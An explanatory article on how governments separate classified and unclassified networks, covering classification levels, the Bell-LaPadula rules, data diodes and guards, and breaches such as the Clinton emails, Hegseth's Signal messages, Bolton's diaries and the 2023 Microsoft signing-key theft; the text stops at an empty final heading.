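# Separating classified from unclassified networks: how well it has kept secrets from state attackers

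## How governments separate classified and unclassified networks

Governments mostly keep classified information on separate computers, on networks that ordinary internet traffic is not supposed to reach. Information is classified when a government formally marks it because its disclosure would damage national security. Everything else, from payroll to most email, runs on internet-connected networks much like a company's. Security staff call the more highly classified of two networks the high side and the less classified (or unclassified) one the low side. Governments separate the networks largely because of state attackers, which are intelligence or military services, or groups working for them, that break into computer systems and have the resources to keep trying for years.

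The American version has the most detailed public documents, so most of the terms below are American.

### Classification levels

In the United States, the President sets classification levels by executive order. President Obama's 2009 order, Executive Order 13526 (published on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page), allows three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause. Confidential information could cause "damage" to national security if disclosed, Secret information "serious damage", and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must concern a subject on a fixed list, which includes military plans, intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction.

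Some of the order's other conditions strongly affect what ends up on the unclassified side. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it, so a private company's own research normally falls outside the system, however useful it would be to a foreign intelligence service. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, officials must leave it unclassified, so borderline material goes on the connected network by default. If the doubt is about the level, they must use the lower one. In practice, officials often over-classify, and the White House presented the order partly as a remedy for this.

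The classification scheme is older than computers. Ross Anderson (2008), in *Multilevel Security*, traces it to the Second World War and the Cold War, when NATO governments moved towards common markings. Secret originally meant that a leak could cause deaths, and Top Secret that it could cause many. Officials hold clearances at the same levels, with stricter background checks for higher ones, and may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its marking. The most sensitive files, such as those that would expose an agent or an intercept, also carry codewords, and a reader must hold every codeword on the file. The United States calls this material sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

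Allies' classification levels do not match exactly. When Anderson was writing, Britain had an extra level called Restricted, just below Confidential. He notes that an unclassified American document became Restricted when it arrived in Britain and Confidential when it returned to the United States.

### NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's long-distance networks, offers a separate data service for each tier. DISA's *Defense Information System Network Connection Process Guide* (2023) lists NIPRNet for "sensitive but unclassified" data, SIPRNet for Secret, and JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, for Top Secret and SCI.

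| Marking | Expected harm from disclosure | Main US defence network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top Secret (and SCI) | Exceptionally grave damage | JWICS |
| Secret | Serious damage | SIPRNet |
| Confidential | Damage | None of its own; SIPRNet can hold it |
| Unclassified | None that meets the test for classifying | NIPRNet |

An older DISA fact sheet, *Network Services (NS)*, shows more clearly how the two networks are used. NIPRNet supports unclassified "combat support applications" and gives its users access to the internet. SIPRNet carries the Global Command and Control System, military messaging and joint planning. The internet-connected network therefore handles more than office work, including much of what an army needs to move and supply itself.

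Many staff need more than one of these networks. A desk in an operations centre may have a switch that moves one keyboard and screen between several physically separate networks, with coloured labels to identify each network.

Other governments separate their networks in similar ways. Canada's defence department has a Defence Wide Area Network for everyday work and a Consolidated Secret Network Infrastructure for Secret material. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, Singapore's defence ministry keeps its more sensitive information on networks with no internet connection and does other work on unclassified networks.

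### No reading up, no writing down

The rule behind this design grew out of the US Air Force's concern in the early 1970s about time-sharing mainframes, on which people with different clearances might use one machine at once. Commercial operating systems had poor protection, and each time a bug was fixed, another seemed to appear. Anderson recounts a serious scare when the Pentagon's World Wide Military Command and Control System was found to be vulnerable to Trojan horses (programs with a hidden function the user would not have chosen). For a time only people with Top Secret clearance could use the system, which was inconvenient.

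Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, put the problem into mathematics. Their model has subjects, which are running programs standing in for users, and objects, which are files and other data. A subject S may have access to an object O only if

f₁(S) ≥ f₂(O) and f₃(S) ⊇ f₄(O)

Here f₁ is the subject's clearance, f₂ is the object's classification, and f₃ and f₄ are their respective sets of need-to-know categories. The condition means that your clearance must be at least as high as the file's marking, and you must hold every category the file carries. Bell and LaPadula then used induction to prove what they called the Basic Security Theorem. It states that if a system starts with no forbidden access, never changes a label, and grants new access only where the condition holds, it can never reach a state in which somebody has forbidden access.

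The rule for reading is known as "no read up". The March 1973 report has no rule for writing, although its closing pages warn that a program with permission to add to a file might add material classified above that file, which someone with a lower clearance could then read. Bell and LaPadula later added a rule against this, known as "no write down". Under the 1976 wording, as given in lecture slides from Portland State University (2008), a program that is reading one file may alter another only if the second is classified at least as high as the first.

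An example with two users shows why the model needs both rules. Ruth has a Top Secret clearance, Sam has a Secret one, and they share a machine. Sam tries to open Ruth's Top Secret file and the system refuses. He then writes a program for formatting reports, hides extra instructions in it and leaves it in a shared folder. When Ruth runs the program, it has her permissions, so it can read her Top Secret file without breaking the "no read up" rule. The hidden instructions then copy the contents into one of Sam's Secret files, where he can read them. With "no write down" in force, the copying fails, because a program with a Top Secret file open cannot write to a Secret one. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes the same trick and says that ordinary operating systems could not prevent it.

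The drawback is that Ruth can't send Sam even a note about lunch while she has that file open, because the system can't distinguish the note from the secret.

These rules have gaps that also appear in real networks. Under a revised theorem in the 1973 report, a system can lower a file's classification while it runs and still count as secure. The computer scientist John McLean later showed how much this allows by describing a "System Z" that obeys both rules, but in which any user can ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily, so that everybody can read everything. Bell objected that System Z cheated by changing labels, and McLean replied that the model did not forbid this. The usual repair is to add a condition that labels never change, or never change in ways that break the policy. But real organisations have to declassify things. An analyst who edits a Top Secret report down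 to a Secret one breaks the rule, for example, and Anderson points out that most real applications need a "trusted subject", a person or program with permission to break it.

The other, simpler weakness is that both rules protect secrecy but neither protects the high side from what comes into it. Sam may not read Ruth's files, but the rules let him send files up to her. Hostile code can therefore travel upwards without breaking either rule, and malware on USB drives has done so.

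Enforcing these rules on a single shared computer proved hard. The part of the system that had to be trusted tended to grow to include most of the operating system, and application software had to be rewritten. As hardware got cheaper, it became easier to buy separate equipment for classified work. Cryptosmith describes sites that bought computers solely for highly classified work, despite the cost, because they did not want to risk a leak. Separate networks enforce the Bell-LaPadula rule with separate cables and locked rooms. A SIPRNet terminal can't read data on JWICS if no path connects them, and whoever runs the few paths that do exist decides what may move down to the less classified network.

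### What "isolated" can mean

People use "isolated", "separate" and "air-gapped" for at least three arrangements, and an attacker would have to approach each of them differently.

A computer or network is air-gapped, in the strict sense, when it has no network connection to less trusted ones, so that data crosses only when somebody carries it. Some people also use "air gapping" to mean carrying data across the gap on a disc. ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping*, an encyclopedia entry by Melvin Deaile, adds that the computer must be off public wireless networks as well. It also mentions American standards, under a programme called TEMPEST, for safe distances and metal enclosures, since a nearby receiver might pick up the signals that electronic equipment gives off. To reach an air-gapped machine, an attacker needs a person or an object to go into the building.

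A classified network that spans the world can hardly work that way between its own sites. Its traffic generally travels as encrypted data over lines that also carry other traffic. DISA's *Network Services* page describes the Defense Information Systems Network as one worldwide network "partitioned by security demands", and lists NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS as data services on it. DISA's older fact sheet describes a test service that passes encrypted classified and unclassified traffic over the same routers, on infrastructure that it calls identical to NIPRNet's and SIPRNet's. Somebody who taps such a line gets ciphertext. The separation then depends on the encryption devices, the keys and the computers at each end, and on people wiring and configuring them correctly.

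The third arrangement is segmentation, which divides a system into zones and controls the traffic between them, usually with firewalls. (An air gap is the extreme case, in which no traffic is permitted.) A small, more tightly controlled zone inside a larger network is called an enclave. A firewall leaves a live path between zones, so the protection is only as good as its rules and the software that enforces them. DISA's 2023 guide includes procedures for a firewalled gateway zone through which other federal agencies connect to SIPRNet.

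SIPRNet is not air-gapped under the strict definition, though people often describe it that way. It has gateways and approved devices that pass data to and from networks at other levels. A small laboratory network in one locked room may well have a true air gap. The difference matters when a government or company reports whether an "isolated" network was safe, because an attacker with no one on site can still try to get through a firewall remotely.

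### Why data still crosses, and by what routes

A classified network would go out of date fairly quickly if nothing could be brought into it. Its analysts need maps, news and reports that start out unclassified, and its operating systems need security patches, which software companies publish on the internet. The Cipher Brief notes that updating and patching an isolated network also gives attackers an opportunity. Information also has to move down to less classified networks. A commander who plans on SIPRNet may have to send orders to units or suppliers who are not on it, and a warning drawn from Top Secret intelligence is of little use to troops who can't receive it. Defence slides published by the NDIA, an American defence industry association, give sharing with coalition partners as a main reason for connecting separated networks.

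An approved crossing is called a cross-domain solution. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* defines these as controlled interfaces that let people access or transfer information between security domains, manually or automatically. "Access" means that a user can view two networks from one desk without moving anything between them. "Transfer" means that a file or message crosses from one network to the other, and transfer methods differ a lot in what they check.

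The simplest device for linking the two networks is the data diode, which carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other, and no equipment for sending data back. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page, compares it to an air gap with a one-way link from low to high added. Ordinary network protocols rely on acknowledgements from the receiver, which a diode makes impossible. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, from the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, explains that the workaround is to end the protocol on the sending side and restart it on the receiving side. A diode that carries data from low to high physically enforces "no write down", so no software fault on the high side can send a secret back through it. But it restricts only the direction of data, so an infected file can reach the high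 side as easily as a clean one.

A guard sits between two networks and checks the content of each message or file against a set of rules before letting it pass. Depending on the setup, the rules may cover the file's format, its classification label, forbidden words, signs of malware, and whether an authorised person has approved the release. Traffic from high to low generally needs a guard or something similar, because the Bell-LaPadula rule would otherwise block all of it. In effect, a guard is the trusted subject implemented as a separate device. It can catch a file labelled Secret on its way to an unclassified network, but it has much more trouble detecting a Secret fact that someone has retyped, without a label, in a few harmless-looking words.

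The US government controls guards centrally because a fault in one could open a classified network to a lower one. The NSA office sets design rules under the name "Raise the Bar", and according to slides hosted by INCOSE, a systems engineering society, it also sets filtering requirements and runs the testing programme. The AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports that its transfer device X-ARBITOR spent months in laboratory assessment before the office put it on its approved list. Slides from CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre, trace the office's national powers to a presidential memorandum of January 2022, and the NSA's wider role as "National Manager" for national security systems to an earlier directive. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a policy that designates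 the NSA director as national manager and re-establishes the interagency Committee on National Security Systems.

People also carry data between domains by hand, a method that Nick Bachicha, who leads this work at Sandia National Laboratories, lists as "sneakernet" alongside diodes. ABC-CLIO's entry describes the usual practice as writing the data to a CD-ROM on the low side and inserting the disc on the high side. The checks depend on local procedure and might include a malware scan on a separate machine, a log entry and a second person's signature. The choice of removable media matters because a finished write-once disc can bring in malware, but the high-side machine can't write anything onto it, whereas a USB drive can also carry data back out. USB drives are small, and a cleared employee who means to take files out doesn't need an approved device.

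### What stays on the unclassified side

Unclassified information ranges from press releases to the maintenance records of fighter aircraft. The US government calls the sensitive part controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires agencies to protect. A 2010 executive order created the category to replace a variety of agency markings such as "For Official Use Only". CUI may legally be kept on networks with internet connections, under security requirements much weaker than those for Secret material. Participants at a planning meeting on computer security told the National Academies that unclassified networks are often just as important as classified ones, even for national security, and just as likely to attract a sophisticated attacker.

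Classified information also gets onto unclassified systems by mistake. This is called spillage, which means classified information appearing on any system not approved to hold it. For example, someone might read a Secret report on SIPRNet and then summarise it in an email on NIPRNet. This can happen without an attacker reaching the classified network, and even when every diode and guard works as designed. The information remains classified, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify it. But it now has only the protection of an ordinary mail server, and copies may exist in backups and in every recipient's inbox.

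Aggregation is harder to deal with because it can happen without anyone making a mistake. It occurs when many individually harmless records become more sensitive because they are held or read together. One delivery note for fuel at a naval base reveals little, but a year of them, read with the catering orders and the crew's leave requests, might show when ships sail. Section 1.7(e) of the order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items.

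The rule that a collection of unclassified items can itself be classified is sensible but limited. An official has to notice that the collection reveals more than its parts, which is easier with a finished report than with a database that grows by a few hundred rows a day. The rule also leaves the separate items unclassified, so they can stay on unclassified networks. A foreign service that steals enough of them can compile them itself, without being bound by US classification rules.

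### The questions for each case

In a breach disclosed in 2017, intruders got into an unclassified network at Singapore's defence ministry. The ministry kept its more sensitive information on air-gapped networks, and according to The Cipher Brief, the breach went no further because the intruders could not reach them. The separation did not protect the data on the unclassified network.

The cases in the following sections get the same treatment, with four questions for each:

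- What did the organisation keep on which side?
- How did the attacker or insider take it?
- What did the separation stop?
- What did it not stop?

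## Classified information found in officials' unclassified email

Nobody knows how much classified information is in the US government's unclassified email, because nobody routinely reads all of it to check. Recipients tend to notice and report spillage one message at a time. The FBI's investigation of Hillary Clinton's email is a rare exception, and it produced the most thorough public count of classified information in one senior official's unclassified email. Clinton used a private email server for her government work as Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. After this became public, the FBI read about 30,000 of her work emails and asked the agencies concerned which ones contained classified information. She was running for president when the FBI announced its findings, so people have mostly argued about them as a judgment of her conduct.

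### What the FBI counted

Clinton's lawyers separated her work emails from her personal ones and gave the work emails to the State Department in December 2014. When FBI investigators found an email that might contain classified information, they sent it to the agency that probably "owned" the information. The agency then decided whether the information was classified when the email was sent and, if not, whether it should be classified now.

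Comey announced the results on July 5, 2016 (*Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey on the Investigation of Secretary*, 2016). The agencies found that 110 emails, in 52 chains, contained information that was classified when they were sent or received. They later "up-classified" about 2,000 others to Confidential. The FBI recovered several thousand more work emails from old devices, other officials' archived accounts and fragments on a decommissioned server. Three of those contained information that was classified at the time.

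| Level when sent | Chains among the 30,000 emails | Emails among those recovered later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top Secret | 8 | 0 |
| Secret | 36 | 1 |
| Confidential | 8 | 2 |

On these figures, roughly one email in 270 contained information that was already classified. That rate is low, but it amounts to about two emails a month over four years. Some of the material was very sensitive, including seven chains about Special Access Programs, which limit access to fewer people than a Top Secret clearance alone would.

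The 2,000 up-classified emails are little evidence of rule-breaking, since the information in them was not classified when people sent it. But they suggest how sensitive ordinary diplomatic email is. About one email in fifteen contained something that a reviewer later thought would damage national security if disclosed.

Very few of the emails carried classification markings. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018) reports that Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, recalled three chains with a small "C" for Confidential. PBS News reported that Clinton told the FBI she had assumed the "C" markings indicated alphabetical order.

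An official can't simply forward a message from a classified network to an ordinary address, and a copied document would normally keep its markings. Since the markings were missing, people probably typed most of the classified facts into emails from memory. If so, the separation did fairly well at keeping classified files on classified networks, but it couldn't stop people from writing down what they remembered.

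### The State Department's own review

The State Department finished its own investigation in 2019, after more than three years. It covered 33,000 emails, and the department found 38 current and former officials "culpable" in 91 violations, as the Associated Press' *38 people cited for violations in Clinton email probe* (2019) reported. There were another 497 violations for which the department could hold nobody culpable, according to a summary held by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. In about 85 percent of the 588 violations, then, the department had a security failure and no one to blame for it. (The department counted violations and the FBI counted emails, so the 588 and the 110 are not rival answers to the same question.)

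The reviewers found "no persuasive evidence" of systemic, deliberate mishandling. They thought staff generally knew the security rules and did their best to follow them. Comey had earlier called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless" and said the department in general lacked the care for classified information found elsewhere in government. Neither judgement is ideal evidence, because the State Department was assessing its own people and Comey acknowledged that the department's culture had not been the focus of his investigation. They may both be right, since people who know a rule can still break it regularly if following it is slow enough.

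### Powell, Rice's staff and an ambassador

Classified information had also reached officials' unclassified email under earlier secretaries. While examining email practices under five secretaries, from Madeleine Albright to John Kerry, the State Department Office of Inspector General asked the department about 19 older documents. The department replied in December 2015 that 12 of them contained information classified as Secret or Confidential, according to a memo from the office. Two of the 12 were emails sent to Colin Powell's personal account. The other ten had gone to personal or unclassified accounts belonging to a member of Condoleezza Rice's immediate staff and another senior official.

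Powell disagreed that the messages he received were classified, according to Nextgov's *State IG* (2016). The finding that they were depends on a judgement the department made almost eleven years after he left office. Rice herself did not use private email for government business, according to PBS News' *5 things you might have missed in the Clinton email report*.

These numbers are much smaller than Clinton's, but the department was answering questions about 19 documents, whereas the FBI read about 30,000 emails. The difference therefore doesn't show that Powell's or Rice's offices were more careful. The inspector general's findings show that classified information got into unclassified email under secretaries from both parties, and that aides as well as secretaries received it.

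The inspector general found only three State Department officials who had relied exclusively on private email for daily business: Clinton, Powell and Scott Gration, then ambassador to Kenya. In 2011 Gration authorised his embassy staff to use private email too. The department sent a security adviser to tell him that this was against policy, and he later resigned.

Officials also used private accounts for reasons unrelated to secrecy from foreign governments. In 2009 Powell warned Clinton by email that if people learned of her BlackBerry, her messages might become public records, and wrote that he "got around it". He was concerned about records law, but the government's security staff also can't see messages that are kept out of its archive.

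### Why people write classified facts in ordinary email

Classified information ends up in unclassified email largely for practical reasons. A terminal for a classified network is normally in a secured room, and senior officials spend much of their day elsewhere, carrying a phone. If a colleague abroad needs an answer within half an hour on a Sunday, the proper course may be to drive to the office, log on, and hope that the colleague is also at a classified terminal. Sending an email that leaves out the sensitive words is much quicker.

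Prosecutors in the Clinton case found that senders often avoided specific classified facts and terms to try to "talk around" the secret, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. This was a main reason prosecutors decided that Clinton and her senior aides had not intended to put classified information on an unclassified system. They also noted that the emails lacked proper markings and went to other officials for work purposes, and they brought no charges.

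Talking around a secret protects it less than the sender probably hopes. "The thing we discussed on Tuesday is on for tonight" contains no classified word, but anyone who can read the rest of the correspondence may be able to work out what the thing is. Classification also applies to information however it is worded, so an agency can find its secret in an email whose author thought they had left it out.

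An unmarked email from a trusted colleague looks unclassified, so the recipient replies to it or forwards it, and the quoted text spreads the classified information further. The 110 emails were in 52 chains, about two per chain. Prosecutors noted that Clinton relied on her department's staff to handle classified information properly. The officials who forwarded messages to her may have relied on the original senders in the same way.

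Some classified information is also in the newspapers. At the time of Clinton's emails, the United States generally did not acknowledge drone strikes, although journalists wrote about them regularly. Clinton told the FBI that she had not worried about whether discussion of a future strike was classified, and that there were many conversations about strikes that never happened. Under Executive Order 13526, a secret stays classified after it leaks. An official who forwards a news story about a secret programme and adds a comment may therefore be sending classified information, even if millions of people have read the story. The rule has a purpose, because the official's comment may confirm to a foreign reader that the story is true.

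Agencies disagree about what is classified. A diplomat might hear something from a foreign minister over dinner and put it in an unclassified email, while an intelligence agency that learned the same thing from an intercept considers it secret. The FBI let the agency that owned the information decide. That was sensible, but it probably favors classification, since the owner has more to lose from a leak than from slow diplomacy.

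Information that foreign governments share in confidence causes a similar problem. The executive order presumes that disclosing it would damage national security, and diplomats routinely write about it. This may account for some of the 2,000 emails that agencies later classified as Confidential.

### How far the count can be trusted

The rate of one email in 270 comes from a single mailbox, the Secretary of State's. People write to a Secretary of State about more sensitive matters than they would raise with a visa clerk, so the rate for the whole department could be much lower. The set of emails was also incomplete. Clinton's lawyers selected the work emails using header information and search terms, without reading every message, and 31,830 others that they judged personal were deleted. Comey thought it likely that some work emails were permanently lost.

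Clinton's use of a private server affects the count less than it may seem. Much of her correspondence was with colleagues at government addresses, so the State Department's unclassified system also held copies. This allowed the FBI to recover some of the missing emails from other officials' archived accounts. If Clinton had used a government address, those classified facts would still have been on an unclassified network, though one with better monitoring.

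The FBI team concentrated on Clinton's own servers and devices and did not try to measure spillage across the rest of the State Department. Witnesses told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they saw systemic problems with classified information at the department, and that following them all up would have taken years. This suggests there was more to find, but the witnesses were also explaining why they had not looked, and they did not estimate how much there was.

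No one has established that a foreign service stole anything from the server. The FBI found no direct evidence of a successful break-in, but Comey said investigators would probably not have seen any even if one had occurred, given the system and the likely attackers. One reason, according to State Department reviewers quoted in The Washington Times (2019), is that a private system lacks the department's "network monitoring and intrusion detection capabilities".

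Comey said that hostile actors had broken into the private accounts of people who regularly corresponded with Clinton, and that it was "possible" they had also broken into hers. An earlier draft of his statement said "reasonably likely". Yates later objected that his account gave the impression that the server could have been hacked when nobody really knew. "Possible" seems about right, because the lack of traces is weak evidence that the server was safe and no evidence of a theft. Foreign services have certainly broken into other officials' unclassified mailboxes.

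### Pete Hegseth's Signal messages

By 2025 some officials were having these conversations on messaging apps. On March 14, 2025, the commander of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, emailed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about planned strikes against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The email was classified SECRET//NOFORN, meaning Secret and not for release to foreigners.

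The next day, at 11:44 a.m. Washington time, Hegseth used his personal phone to send the number of crewed US aircraft and their strike times to a group on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app. The strikes began at about 1:45 p.m., according to the Defense Department Office of Inspector General (2025). The group included the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom another official had added by mistake, and the magazine later published the messages.

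The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available* (2025) compared the published messages with the Central Command email and found that some of the information matched. Defense One (2025) reported that investigators had to rely on the magazine's transcript because the messages on Hegseth's phone had been deleted automatically. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement.

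The inspector general concluded that Hegseth had broken a Pentagon instruction that forbids officials to use personal devices for official business or send nonpublic information over unapproved apps. The messages also created a risk of compromise that could have harmed personnel and the mission, according to a passage quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*. This finding of risk does not mean that the Houthis or anyone helping them read the messages in time.

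The inspector general's report did not exonerate Hegseth, though his spokesman called it a "TOTAL exoneration". It did find, in his favour, that he had the authority to declassify the material, as the Associated Press' *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal* (2025) noted. If he had validly declassified it before sending it, there was strictly speaking no spillage, because the information was no longer classified. The danger to the pilots would have been the same either way. Strike times are most useful to an enemy in the last few hours before an attack, which is when Hegseth sent them.

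Signal's encryption would have stopped someone who intercepted the messages from reading them, but it offers no protection against a person added to the group by mistake or spyware on a member's phone. The classified system had delivered the commander's email to an authorised reader as intended, but it could not control what that reader then typed into another device.

Eight Pentagon officials told investigators that Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed nonpublic defence business, News From The States reported. One official said Hegseth had posted the same strike details in a second group. Hegseth gave investigators no information about that group. The inspector general described the record-keeping problems caused by Signal and similar apps as "DoD-wide" and published a separate report on them the same day.

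### John Bolton's diaries

John Bolton was President Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019. Prosecutors say he took handwritten notes on yellow notepads during the working day, at the White House and in other secure places, then typed them up and sent them to two relatives. Zero Day's article on the charges, *John Bolton Indictment Provides Interesting Details About Hack of His AOL Account*, describes more than a thousand pages sent through AOL, Gmail and an encrypted messaging app, often in documents of 10 to 25 pages. He followed one 24-page document with the message "None of which we talk about!!!" The relatives acted as informal editors for what became a diary, and later a book.

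The diary included foreign adversaries' military plans, covert American operations, and intelligence from human sources and intercepted communications, some of it Top Secret and compartmented, according to *Former U.S. National Security Advisor, John R. Bolton II, Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. Convenience explains this case less well than the Clinton emails, because Bolton had no urgent government business to settle with his relatives. His position also entitled him to a secure room at home for handling classified material, NOTUS reported.

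Sometime between September 2019 and July 2021, somebody broke into Bolton's AOL account. His representative told the FBI on July 6, 2021, and wrote that the intruder appeared to be in Iran. Later that month the intruder sent a threatening email with some of the stolen material attached. In August another message threatened to release the passages that Bolton had removed from his book after government reviewers found classified information in the manuscript. Bolton's side passed the first threat to the FBI but did not mention that the account contained national defence information. In June 2022 the FBI gave an intelligence agency emails from the account, and the agency judged that they contained Top Secret information.

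Nobody has alleged that the intruder reached a classified network. The intruder didn't need to, because Bolton had already carried the information out on paper and typed it into a consumer email account. Security officers can block a computer's USB ports, but they can't stop a national security adviser from taking notes, because the job requires it.

The public evidence for Iran's involvement is thinner. Bolton's representative did not explain why he suspected someone there, and neither did prosecutors in the indictment. After the guilty plea, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland still described the hacker only as "believed to be associated with" Iran. Prosecutors were more definite at sentencing, when they wrote that Bolton had put secrets "directly in the hands of" an adversary. They may have classified evidence for this, but on the public record the link to Iran is still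 an allegation. The indictment also leaves unclear whether the hacker took the diary documents or only had access to an account that contained them.

A grand jury indicted Bolton in October 2025 on eight counts of transmitting national defence information and ten of retaining it. He called the case political. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to one retention count under an agreement that resolved the other seventeen. ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) reported that he admitted using personal email to send classified information to his wife and daughter. He also agreed to pay $2.25 million, roughly what he had earned from the book.

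Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced Bolton to six months in prison on December 4, 2026. Prosecutors had asked for five years and the defence for probation. Bolton's lawyer called his conduct "careless" and "perhaps even reckless" but denied that he had intentionally disclosed secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison for mishandling* (2026). The lawyer also accused the administration of exaggerating the offence to punish a critic of the president. But the investigation began before Trump returned to office, and Chuang, an Obama nominee, formed his own view from classified submissions. He said some of the material concerned the country's most protected secrets, and that exposing intelligence sources could get them killed. Bolton is due to report to prison on February 8, 2027.

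## Thefts of officials' unclassified email, 2014 to 2023

Russian hackers got into the unclassified email of the State Department, the White House and the Pentagon's Joint Staff in 2014 and 2015. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials who dealt with China. After the Russian intrusions, officials said the hackers had not reached any classified system, and no public evidence contradicts them. The hackers still took a lot of information that the government wanted to keep private.

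### Russian intrusions in 2014 and 2015

In October 2014 the White House disclosed suspicious activity on the unclassified network that serves the president's staff. A few weeks later the State Department shut down its unclassified email worldwide. Officials at first called the shutdown routine maintenance, according to Fortune's *U.S. State Department Suffers Worldwide Email Outage* (2017). A senior official then acknowledged "activity of concern" in the email system but said there had been "no compromise of any of the department's classified systems", as Defense One's *State Department and White House Networks Hacked at the Same Time* (2014) reported.

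Perez and Prokupecz, in *How the U.S. thinks Russians hacked the White House*, reported for CNN that investigators believed the hackers had broken into the State Department before the White House. The investigators believed the hackers took over a State Department email account and used it to send the White House a phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment or giving up a password.

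The State Department had trouble getting the hackers out. The NSA fought them for 24 hours in November 2014, and whenever its staff cut the link between the malware and the server controlling it, the hackers set up a new one, according to the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. The department took parts of its unclassified network offline again in March 2015, Lee (2015) reported in *State Dept unclassified computer network back online*.

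*Russian Hackers Read Obama’s Unclassified Emails, Officials Say*, in the New York Times, reported that the hackers at the White House had got into the email archives of people President Obama regularly wrote to, and found messages he had sent and received. Officials would not say how many messages there were or how sensitive they were. The hackers did not appear to have reached the servers that handled his BlackBerry. CNN's sources said the hackers had also seen non-public details of the president's schedule in real time. White House officials said no classified network had been compromised, and senior officials said there was no evidence that the hackers had got into JWICS, the Top Secret network.

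In the summer of 2015, hackers broke into the unclassified email of the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The hackers sent 30,000 emails to a West Coast university. Recipients forwarded four of them to members of the Joint Staff, and one person opened one. Within an hour the hackers had the login credentials of the chairman, General Martin Dempsey, and hundreds of other senior officers, according to CBS News' *Russian hack almost brought the U.S. military to its knees*. The Pentagon took the network down and spent about two weeks replacing hardware and software. Fortune (2015) reported that officials had told NBC News the hackers took no classified information.

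### The stolen Microsoft signing key

By 2023 the State and Commerce departments kept their everyday email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, so the messages were stored in the company's data centres. The fullest public account of that summer's email theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major breaches for the Department of Homeland Security. It attributed the theft to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government.

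When you sign in to email on the web, an identity system checks your password and gives your browser a token, a piece of data that identifies you. The identity system signs the token with a secret cryptographic key. The mail server checks the signature and lets you in, so you don't have to enter your password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make a token in your name without knowing your password.

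Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them at all after that process led to a major outage in 2021. Microsoft had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

Customers had asked Microsoft to list its consumer and business keys in one place. Microsoft did so, but didn't properly update the software that checks tokens to distinguish between the two kinds of key. Exchange Online therefore accepted tokens for business and government accounts that were signed with a consumer key, which it should have rejected. The hackers could use the key and this flaw to open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

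They used this access sparingly. Microsoft counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included:

- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary
- Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China
- Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia
- Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee and a member of the House Taiwan Caucus

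The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department had identified six affected accounts by June 19 and later found seven more. Some of the first six belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing, which the board dates to June 16 to 21. The department told the FBI that hackers had accessed its mailboxes between June 13 and June 20, so they could probably read some of his staff's email while he was travelling.

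Moving email to one large provider also meant that a single theft could expose several organisations. In 2014, hackers who had spent months inside the State Department's network still had to trick somebody at the White House to get in there. In 2023, hackers used one stolen key to open mailboxes at the State Department, the Commerce Department and several British organisations, none of which had made a mistake that let the hackers in.

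### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. On June 15, 2023, the department's security staff saw odd activity in the mail system, and the next day a detection rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule used a log of each time mailbox items were opened. Staff had worked out which applications normally opened them, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. It had produced false alarms before, and these alerts could have had an innocent cause too, but staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft disabled the key on June 24.

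The State Department could write this rule only because it paid for Microsoft's premium government licence, which included the log. Few if any other victims had bought it. Commerce learned of the theft from Microsoft a week after State's discovery. Microsoft first told Commerce that the theft had happened on June 21, then found from its own logs that the hackers had first got in on June 6. Commerce couldn't check these dates, because Microsoft could turn on the better logging but had kept no such records for the earlier period. Tests by CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, indicated that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in this log, so other customers might also have caught them if they had had it. The board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs.

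### What Microsoft could not explain

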